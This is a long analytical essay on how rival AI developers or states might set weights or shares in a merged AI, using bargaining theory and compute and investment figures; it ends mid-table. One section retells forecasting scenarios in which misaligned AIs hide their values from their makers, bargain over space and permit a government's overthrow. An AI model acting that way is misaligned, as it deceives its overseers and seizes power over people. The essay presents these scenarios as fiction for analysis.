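# Setting initial weights from bargaining power in an AI race

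## What the weights in a shared AI decide

In an AI race, several developers each try to be first to build AI far more capable than their rivals' systems. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two such races under way, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and sees only financial and physical limits on either. Each racer hopes to win a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to take control over all the others, and fears that a rival will win it instead.

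Rivals in an AI race could, in principle, build or run one system together instead of separate ones. This merged AI would act for all of them under an agreed rule that sets how much each party's aims count. The simplest rule gives each party one number, a weight. The system scores each outcome by how good it is for each party (that party's utility), multiplies each score by the party's weight, and picks the outcome with the highest total. Some proposals base the starting weights on the parties' relative power.

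### Why rivals might merge

Racing has drawbacks even for the winner. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do. Each hurries to build its own, which leaves less time to make sure that the system is safe and pursues the aims its builders intended. In the economic model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the market is large enough, firms race towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation among the firms can improve welfare in some versions of the model.

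Uncertainty about who will win is another reason to make a deal. In an example from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. If both value each tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would guarantee each 5,000.

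Two separate AIs could carry out a split like that by treaty, without merging. The argument for merging dates from *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which Wei Dai posted to SL4, a mailing list for early discussion of advanced AI. The post starts with two companies. If they trade, they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on agency costs, the ongoing expense of getting staff to act in the owners' interest. Two AIs that merged could avoid the agency costs too. They would create a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, check its design once, while building it, and hand over everything they own. Dai thought it possible that any society of AIs would end up merging into one.

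That argument assumes the parties' aims can be written as utility functions and averaged. Governments, companies and today's neural networks have no explicit utility functions, so for them "merging" would have to mean something looser, such as jointly designing a successor whose aims are a compromise. A theorem still makes the weighted sum the natural place to start.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

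Suppose two parties hold the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to and differ only in what they want. Every policy open to the merged AI gives a pair of numbers, the first party's expected utility and the second's, and so marks a point on a graph. The AI can also toss a coin between policies, which fills in the straight line between any two points, so the attainable points form a solid shape without dents. The upper-right edge of the shape is the Pareto frontier: the outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Lay a ruler against any point on that edge, at the right angle, and the whole shape lies on one side of it. The slope of the ruler gives a pair of weights, w1 and w2, for which that point maximises

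w1U1 + w2U2

where U1 and U2 are the two parties' utilities. This is the social aggregation theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, in the form that Critch and Russell derive. When the parties share beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights that are never negative.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Different positive weights select different points on the frontier, all of them equally efficient, whether the weights are 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. Two parties who accept the theorem have agreed only that nothing should go to waste, and they still have to settle who gets what.

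The condition about beliefs matters, as Dai noticed within two months of proposing mergers. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) imagines two AIs in front of a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise buy 2 units. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. Separately, both would try, expecting 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect 1.35 units and leave the safe shut, so both AIs would refuse to merge. Critch and Russell's remedy is to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. The weights then shift over time as events bear out one party's predictions or the other's.

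### Weight, share and vote

It is tempting to read a weight of 60 as a claim to 60% of something. Let a merged AI divide 100 units of computing power between two parties with weights 60 and 40. The split depends on how fast each party's appetite for more units falls off:

| Utility that each party gets from x units | Split with weights 60 and 40 |
|---|---|
| x (linear) | 100 / 0 |
| √x (square root) | about 69 / 31 |
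| log x (logarithmic) | 60 / 40 |
| −1/x | about 55 / 45 |

The AI keeps moving units to the first party until the next unit would add as much to the weighted total if it went to the other party. With logarithmic utilities, an extra unit is worth 1/x to a party that already has x, so the AI stops where 60/x equals 40/(100 − x), which is at 60. Each party's share matches its weight only in this case. With square-root utilities, the AI stops where the ratio of the shares equals the square of the ratio of the weights, which is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. The first party then gets about 69 units and the second about 31. With linear utilities, each unit adds 60 to the weighted total if the first party gets it and 40 if the second does, so the first party gets them all.

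The weights are even less closely tied to what each party gets when goods can be divided in only a few ways. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot can give a cake whole to Alice, whole to Bob, or half to each, and both of them value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds of the total leads to the same even split, so bargaining over whether she gets 45% or 55% of the weight would not change the outcome. Just above two thirds, she gets the whole cake.

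Weights work differently from votes. If 60 and 40 were votes under majority rule, the first party could award itself all 100 units, regardless of the shape of either party's utility function, and win every later vote. A weighted sum takes account of how much a decision matters to each party. Suppose a choice would raise the second party's utility by 5 units and lower the first party's by 1. The merged AI would make that choice, because 40 × 5 is more than 60 × 1, but a majority voting in its own interest would block it. A minority party that cares intensely about a few things may therefore do much better with a weight of 40 than with 40% of the votes.

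### Flat frontiers and drawn weights

The linear row of the table shows a case that can cause a merger to fail. When both parties value every unit equally, the Pareto frontier is a straight line from "all to the first" to "all to the second". The party with the larger weight then gets everything, even if the weights are 51 and 49. At exactly 50 and 50, every split on the line ties. No pair of weights singles out a 60/40 split, and a party that expected 40 units from its weight of 40 would get none.

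Dai ran into the same difficulty with one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if its product takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe, and nothing otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the difference were tiny. The other AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an irrational one, since a standard utility maximiser always values at least one of two outcomes at least as highly as a coin toss between them.

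Later forum discussion proposed solving this problem by randomising before the AI is built. The parties bargain over a probability distribution on the weights, draw once from it, and build an ordinary maximiser with the weights drawn. In the linear example, they might give the first party a 60% chance of all the weight and the second a 40% chance, making their expected shares 60 and 40. Parties with linear utilities lose nothing by the gamble, because a 40% chance of 100 units is worth 40 units to them. If the parties are averse to risk and the goods divide smoothly, the frontier is curved and fixed weights work without a lottery. The difficulty with a lottery is that the loser has to hand over its assets after the draw and gets nothing in return.

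The AIs also have to agree on the odds of the draw. Dai supposed that each would want something close to an even chance, which makes sense if the two are about equally strong. But an AI that would win a war three times in ten has reason to accept any chance above 30%, so relative power also affects what odds the AIs would accept.

### What a number means without a scale

A more basic problem with writing "60/40" into an agreement is that utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by ten doesn't change that party's choices, including its choices between gambles, but it does change the merged AI's choices. In the logarithmic example, multiplying the second party's utility by ten has the same effect as raising its weight from 40 to 400, which changes the split from 60/40 to about 13/87.

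The obvious repair is to put both parties on a common scale, but several scales look equally reasonable and give different answers. Suppose the first party has linear utility, the second has square-root utility, and their weights are equal. If the scale runs from 0 for no units to 1 for all 100, the merged AI gives 75 units to the first party and 25 to the second. If it runs from 0 for no units to 1 for an even split of 50, the same preferences and weights give a division of 87.5 and 12.5.

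Weights therefore don't determine an outcome until the parties also agree on how to scale their utilities, and a party that accepts a lower weight may make up for it by negotiating a more favourable scale. Some bargaining rules avoid this problem. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, so rescaling any party's utility doesn't change the outcome.

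### Power as the source of the weights

Proposals that base the weights on power differ over how to measure it. One measure is the chance of winning, so a party with a 70% chance of winning the race gets 70% of the weight. Another is contribution, so a party's weight depends on the compute or capital it brings to the joint project. The third is the threat point, or disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. The parties then bargain only over what the deal adds. These measures can give quite different results. A laboratory with many chips but poor research may contribute a lot and still have little chance of winning. A party that could never win may still be able to ruin the result for everyone else.

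The most detailed pictures of such a bargain come from fiction written by forecasters. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a race between a leading American company and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, the American system, Safer-4, serves its makers, while DeepCent-2 secretly cares nothing for China. The two AIs strike a deal in July 2028. Because Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. According to a footnote, the AIs reach the exact allocation by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government, if Safer-4 wishes, in return for an extra few percent.

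To hold each other to these terms, the AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else. Its overriding task is to enforce the treaty. It needs no weights of its own because its makers have already settled the shares it protects. The other ending is closer to a merger in Dai's sense, because Consensus-1 replaces both sides' AIs and inherits the distorted values of both, with no rival left. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no figures for how much weight each AI's values get.

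A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), does give figures. Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, negotiate with Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies. Shortly before the talks, the pair put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so weights based on the odds would have given them about a tenth. Instead, Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, while Elara-3's side gets the remaining 25% and keeps Earth. This main bargain reflects the threat point, because the pair hold biological and conventional weapons that they are willing to use, and Elara-3 hates destruction and would rather take a smaller share than risk everything. The pair divide their own share by something like contribution, with Deep-2 getting twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

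A company merger in the same scenario shows how widely stakes and aims can differ. When Elaris Labs absorbs its competitor NeuroMorph, NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the new entity and its chief executive becomes president, but the merged company keeps Elaris's model as its only flagship. None of this is evidence about how real AIs would bargain, because the authors chose the terms. AI Futures Project also chose the branch in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model.

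### Whether anyone is negotiating this

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a real negotiation over shares or weights in a joint system. In the forum thread *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), one commenter thought the most valuable early agreement would be for the United States and China to build a joint "consensus" AI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about three possible endgames, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One of them, the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main laboratories or route their research through a single international consortium that supplies models to participating nations, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The plan's appeal is that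 competition would no longer push anyone to release unsafe systems, and OpenAI intends to decide within a year which path to back, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026). Press accounts of the plan do not describe how ownership or control would be divided.

In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about merging the two companies, and Amodei declined. 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) recounts this from earlier Reuters reporting. Recent talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been much narrower. They concern safety standards, and Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* specifies that they do not include joint development of models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes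 a proposed contract under which OpenAI and Anthropic would test each other's commercial models.

Governments are even further away. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition for supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that even that modest promise appears in no written statement from the talks.

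## Shares set by the odds of winning the race

Suppose two parties have linear utility, meaning that each values every unit of resources equally. Racing uses up no resources, the winner takes all 100 units, and both agree that the first party has a 70% chance of winning. The race is then worth 70 units to the first party and 30 to the second, and neither will accept less in a deal. These minimums add up to 100, so the only split both will accept is 70/30, which matches their odds of winning.

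This is the simplest case for setting shares by the odds of winning, but it gives the parties little reason to sign an agreement, because both would be just as happy to race.

### What a risk of ruin adds

Racing can also carry a chance d of ruining both parties, for instance because the winner loses control of a hastily built system. This example assumes that the joint project avoids this risk, that ruin leaves both parties with nothing, and that the 70/30 odds hold if there is no ruin. Each party's minimum then shrinks by the fraction d. With d = 0.2, the first party needs at least 56 units and the second at least 24, which leaves a surplus of 20 units.

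The first party's share can be anywhere from 56 to 76, because the odds do not determine how the parties divide those 20 units. A 70/30 or 60/40 split would work. The first party would rather race than accept half, unless d were at least about 0.29.

If the joint project could fail too, the surplus would shrink to the difference between the two risks. The surplus grows if ruin is worse than getting nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race to deploy AGI in which a misaligned system causes a global catastrophe, with a separate loss, D. If D equals 100 units for each party, the minimums in the example drop to 36 and 4, and the surplus rises to 60.

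Political scientists call this gap between the minimums the bargaining range. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used it to ask why rational states ever fight when war wastes resources they could have divided. If state A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 or each pay $20 for an even chance at all of it. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both gain from any split between $31/$69 and $69/$31.

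*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, suggests a split roughly in proportion to strength, so a state with an 80% chance of winning gets 80% of the expected spoils. That split falls within Fearon's range, but many others do too, so being in the range is not a reason to prefer it.

### The Forethought model

Fearon also pointed out that risk aversion widens the range, and that it would create one even if fighting cost nothing. The model in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* relies only on risk aversion. It extends the earlier example, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, from even odds to any odds. The United States wins with probability p, and China wins otherwise.

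Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for one unit. Racing therefore gives the United States an expected utility of 4p and China 4(1 − p). To turn these back into units, find the guaranteed amount that has the same utility. This is the certainty equivalent, and it is the least that a side would accept in place of the race:

United States: 10^(4p)

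China: 10^(4(1 − p))

Subtracting both from the 10,000 units on the table gives the surplus.

| US chance of winning | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. The United States accepts the split if its expected utility from racing, 4p, is no higher than that, which holds up to a p of about 0.92. By the same reasoning, China accepts if p is at least about 0.08. Between those two values, both sides prefer a certain half to racing for everything.

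The range of splits both sides would accept is much wider than with linear utility. At odds of 70/30, the United States would settle for 631 units, about 6% of the total, instead of the 70% it would require with linear utility. At even odds, both sides would accept any split from 1/99 to 99/1. They would accept a split in proportion to the odds at all the odds in the table, because a risk-averse party prefers receiving the average of a gamble to taking the gamble itself. But the odds only determine the minimum share each side will accept, so the parties need another rule to choose a split within the range.

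When both utilities are logarithmic, each side's weight equals its share, so the same ranges apply to the weights in a merged AI. At even odds, weights of 5 and 95 would still leave both sides better off than racing.

### Signing now or later

The surplus is largest at even odds and nearly disappears as one side becomes certain to win. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* uses this to argue for signing early. Suppose that both sides see the same evidence and update on it rationally. Neither can then expect its odds to improve, because today's estimate would already include any expected improvement. News will move the odds up or down, but the average of tomorrow's possible odds is today's odds, which makes the odds a martingale. A move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards them increases it, so waiting shrinks the surplus on average,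 wherever the odds start.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race today, and news over the next year will change this to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. In a year it will be either 3,688 or 9,577, an average of about 6,633.

In the model, the stronger side has a reason to delay signing, while the weaker side does not, even though its luck might turn. Suppose the two sides split the surplus equally on top of their minimums whenever they sign. Today the United States would get 5,789 units and China 4,211. After the news, the United States would get either 8,154 or 5,186, and China either 1,846 or 4,814. The United States values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 6,503 units, so it gains 714 by waiting. China values its side of the gamble at 2,981, so it loses 1,230.

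Because China loses more from waiting than the United States gains, it can offer the United States extra units to sign at once. Any amount from 714 to 1,230 units leaves both better off than waiting. At exactly even odds, no offer is necessary because neither side gains from delay.

The surplus shrinks while the parties wait because they lose insurance against uncertain later terms. No resources disappear, since a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. The later terms in the example average 6,670 units for the United States and 3,330 for China, and two risk-averse parties would both rather sign for those averages today than wait to learn which terms they will get.

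This reasoning assumes that both parties see the same evidence. A developer with a secret breakthrough expects the public estimate of its odds to rise once the news gets out, so it has good reason to wait. The model also assumes that the parties learn only about the odds, but they may also learn more about what the resources are worth to them or whether anyone can enforce the deal. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did not know how valuable the continent would turn out to be, and they provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made the treaty possible. In an AI race, a short term of that kind would remove much of the insurance the deal provides, because the stronger side could demand terms at renewal that fit the new balance of power.

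Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, suggested another way to sign early without deciding too much. The parties would agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser actors to interpret them fairly later. This would leave room to learn, so it would better suit a party that fears making a mistake than one that fears losing the race, because a party that fears losing wants to know how much it can count on.

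### How much depends on the logarithm

If both sides have linear utility, the Forethought model has no surplus, and the only split both accept again matches their odds of winning. Attitudes to risk therefore matter at least as much as the odds. Suppose the odds are even but the parties' attitudes to risk differ, with linear utility for the United States and logarithmic utility for China. The United States now needs about 5,000 units, while China would still settle for 100. If they divide the surplus equally, the United States gets about 7,450 units and China about 2,550. China gets less because it is more averse to risk, even though its chance of winning is the same.

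A party may even prefer to gamble. If both sides' utility rose with the square of their resources, each would demand 7,071 units at even odds, and no deal would be possible. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. Governments that mainly want to survive probably resemble the logarithmic case, but it is less clear that all developers do. A developer who wants to do as much good as possible with the resources of space might value the second half almost as highly as the first.

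The other strong assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the second mover's share of the market S and predicts that it will be close to zero in an AGI race. If S were 10%, the 70/30 odds from the start of this section would no longer lead to a 70/30 split, even with linear utility and no risk of ruin. The first party would expect 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 units from racing, and the second would expect 34. Giving the loser a share makes a bigger difference with logarithmic utility. Suppose the winner of the Forethought race gets 9,000 units and the loser 1,000. At even odds, each side's minimum rises from 100 units to 3,000, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 4,000, and both sides accept an even split only if p is between about 0.27 and 0.73.

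The race might also end without anyone in control. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance that a state which builds superintelligence alone gains a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%, so many races could still end without one. Suppose the chance is exactly 50%, and that each side ends up with 5,000 units if neither gains the advantage. At even odds, each side's minimum is then about 707 units. The range is narrower than before but still very wide.

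The Forethought model leaves out the risk of shared ruin, which lowers the share a likely winner would demand. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe when the winner has raced, based on surveys of AI researchers. If the Forethought model included that risk, with ruin counted as no worse than losing and the joint project avoiding it, a side certain to beat its rival would value the race at about 2,512 units. It would therefore accept a quarter of the resources. At a risk of about 7.5%, it would accept half. With linear utility and the same 15% risk, a sure winner would still demand 85%.

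Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reject treating races like this as bargaining over shares of a pie, arguing that the reward may be so large that power shifts abruptly to the winner. A large reward does not by itself rule out a bargain. In the Forethought model, raising the winner's prize to a million units lowers the share each side would accept at even odds from one per cent of the total to a tenth of one per cent. The objection is stronger against keeping a bargain than against reaching one, because a winner that gains power abruptly may no longer have any reason to honour it.

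### Estimating the odds

To use any of these rules, the parties need a value for p. Roussel and colleagues calculate it from two numbers. The capability gap, Δ, combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research progress and national income. Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both sides take the same precautions, the leader wins with probability

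P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. With no gap, the odds are even. As the gap grows, the leader's chance of winning rises towards certainty, and faster when σ is small. Only the ratio of the gap to σ matters, so both can be in months. The table shows what a six-month lead would then be worth, with minimum shares from the Forethought model.

| σ | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share, linear utility | Leader's minimum share, logarithmic utility |
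|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| 6 months | 73% | 73% | 8% |
| 24 months | 56% | 56% | 2% |

The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure because there are no past races to superintelligence to fit the curve to, as a sports statistician would fit one to thousands of past matches. The odds also depend on how carefully each side proceeds. With σ at 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues use, a side that races while an equally capable rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning. The odds of winning are therefore not well defined until the parties specify how each would behave without a deal.

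Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same curve with a parameter they call decisiveness, which corresponds to 1/σ. They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because it is clearer how capability leads to success. When researchers still have to search a wide space of ideas, luck matters more and a weaker side still has a real chance of winning.

*Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya of the formulas economists use to turn effort into chances of winning, compares the logistic form with the ratio form. In the simplest ratio form, a party's chance is its effort divided by everyone's effort. If the efforts are 2 and 1, the ratio form gives the leader a 67% chance, and the logistic form with σ = 1 gives it 73%. If both sides double their efforts, the ratio form still gives 67%, but the logistic form gives 88% because it depends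 on the absolute difference, which has doubled. Both sides in an AI race are expanding quickly, so the leader would argue for the logistic form and the follower for the ratio form. Another variant allows for a draw, which suits a race in which there may be no decisive lead.

The size of the gap is no easier to agree on. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from an estimated six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested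 that the gap could widen to nine months, as US export controls reduced access to chips and American companies made their models harder to copy. On one index in that article, the best Chinese model scored 47, 28% below the best American model's 65.

These figures compare different models on different tests, and most cover only public systems. Developers' unreleased models matter more in a race to superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images and other open sources show roughly how much data-centre capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs.

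Better benchmarks might not bring agreement either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Qian blames anxiety and a habit of mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Negotiators who share that anxiety would give a rival better odds of winning than its models justify.

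When the gap is uncertain, the leader's chance of winning should be averaged over the possible leads. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be zero or 12 months, and σ is 2 months. The leader's chance is 50% with no lead and nearly 100% with a 12-month lead, so the average is 75%. Putting the average lead of six months into the formula would instead give 95%. In the Forethought model, the drop from 95% to 75% alone cuts the leader's minimum share from about 65% to about 10%.

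The parties could reduce this uncertainty by measuring their capabilities together, but this is risky. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state trades safety against speed. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn that they are close. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. If two evenly matched sides assessed their capabilities together and their talks then collapsed, the race could be more dangerous than if they had never made the assessment.

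### When both sides expect to win

So far both parties have agreed on p. Suppose instead that each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. With linear utility, each demands 70 of the 100 units, for a total of 140. The 20% risk of ruin from earlier lowers each demand to 56, but the total of 112 is still 12 units more than there are to divide.

Risk aversion makes a deal far more robust to this kind of optimism. In the Forethought model, two sides that each claimed a 90% chance of winning would each need 3,981 units, so an even split would satisfy both. The even split fails only when each side claims more than about 92%. If each claims 95%, they need 12,619 units in total, which rules out a deal.

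Fearon asks how rational parties could disagree about the odds, since parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Analysts might read the same facts differently because the world is complicated, but Fearon counts that as a limit on their rationality. The remaining explanation is that each side has private information about its own strength. Even then, a rational party should realise that its rival's confidence may rest on facts it hasn't seen, and the two could pool what they know, agree on the odds and find a bargain.

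The obstacle is that each side gains by misleading the other. A party that exaggerates its strength may get a larger share, so its rival has no reason to believe what it claims. A party may also need to hide its strength to use it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. They could not tell the Russians this, because the Russians would not have believed them, and revealing their plans would have made winning harder.

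A developer with a secret algorithm is in a similar position. Its rivals would discount an unsupported claim to be ahead, but showing them the algorithm, which would be the most convincing proof, would help them catch up. Fearon's general remedy is to send a signal that a weak party would be unwilling to send. Mobilising troops is one such signal, though it can provoke the war it was meant to avert. The equivalent in an AI race might be a sudden expansion of computing capacity, which would also speed up the race.

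Bets may be a less dangerous way to test the two sides' confidence. Critch and Russell's merger rule shifts weight towards whichever party predicts events better, but a forecast of who would have won the race can't be checked once the parties have merged. They could instead bet on something observable, such as whose next model will score higher on an agreed test. A party that was bluffing would expect to lose share on the bet, so it would have reason to decline.

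Parties that agree on the odds can still fail to reach a deal, because they may not know how much the other side minds losing. Suppose the odds are even, and the United States can't tell whether China's utility is logarithmic, so that 100 units would satisfy it, or linear, so that it needs just over 5,000. Offering China slightly more than half would be safe. Demanding 9,900 units would succeed if China's utility is logarithmic but start the race if it is linear. If the United States has logarithmic utility, demanding 9,900 is the better gamble once it is more than about 85% sure that China's is logarithmic too. It then accepts up to a 15% risk of a race that an even split would have prevented. Fearon proves a more general version of this, in which a state that is unsure of its rival's costs often does best by making a demand that carries some chance of war.

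Optimism can also make a deal more attractive. OscarD, commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, suggested that the two powers build a joint AI, train it on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it reflect on what is right. Each side presumably believes that this reflection would favor its own values, so each expects more from the joint system than a neutral observer would predict, and the deal looks better to both. At least one side is probably wrong, though, and a side that began to doubt that its values would prevail would want a guaranteed share instead.

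## Shares set by compute or capital contributed

Shares in a joint project could be based on the chips and money each party contributes, as they are when investors found a company. An auditor can count these contributions, whereas nobody can observe a party's odds of winning the race. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a contribution, how much each contribution is worth, on what date to value it, and how to convert the result into equity or votes.

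Suppose A brings 80% of the chips and 20% of the researchers to a joint project, and B brings the rest. If chips and researchers count equally, each party gets half. If chips count for 80% of the total, A gets 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The same contributions produce different shares depending on how much chips count relative to researchers, so the parties would argue about that as hard as they would about the shares.

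The date matters because computing capacity is growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose A contributes 100 units of compute today and B contributes 100 identical units in a year. If the parties count units, they split the project equally. If they count each contribution as a fraction of the world's capacity on the day it arrives, A's is worth 3.3 times as much as B's, and the split is 77/23. Measuring contributions at a future date also gives each party a reason to build up whatever counts toward its share.

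The simplest rule makes votes and equity proportional to contributions, but a charter can add a floor, a cap, or non-voting shares that pay profits. Converting contributions into weights in a merged AI is riskier for a small contributor, because with linear utilities the party with the larger weight gets everything.

Even when the parties agree on a measure, it can give one of them a share it would refuse. With linear utility and no risk of ruin, a party with a 30% chance of winning the race and 10% of the compute would turn down 10% of the project. In the logarithmic model from the last section, it would accept, because its minimum acceptable share at those odds is below 1%.

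### How the choice of measure changes the shares

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems and puts about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

Shares based on customs records are different. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China's share is about 18% by number of chips, because China depends more on less powerful chips. The US share also varies by period. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60% to 63% of new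 compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

All these figures assign a chip to the country where it is located. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns it to its owner instead. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign data centres supply about a fifth of the compute China uses. If the chips inside China are 10% of the world's total, adding rented ones at that rate would bring China's share to 12.5%.

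China probably could not contribute its rented or smuggled chips. The rented chips belong to someone else, and to get credit for the smuggled ones, China would have to admit to having them. The American government has a similar problem, since it would need a law or the consent of a few companies before it could pledge their chips to a joint project.

Ownership and location also differ in other countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor its location in a country is enough on its own to give that country's government control.

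The ratio of American to Chinese capital depends on which spending is counted. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. For the same year, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure and China to spend nearly $100 billion, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Private investment leaves out government money, which matters more in China. For 2026, Heffernan reports projected capital spending of $764 billion by the five largest American cloud and internet companies and $102 billion by China's major ones.

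The table shows how the United States and China would divide a project that only the two of them joined.

| What counts as the contribution | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of supercomputers on a country's territory, 2025 | 83% | 17% |
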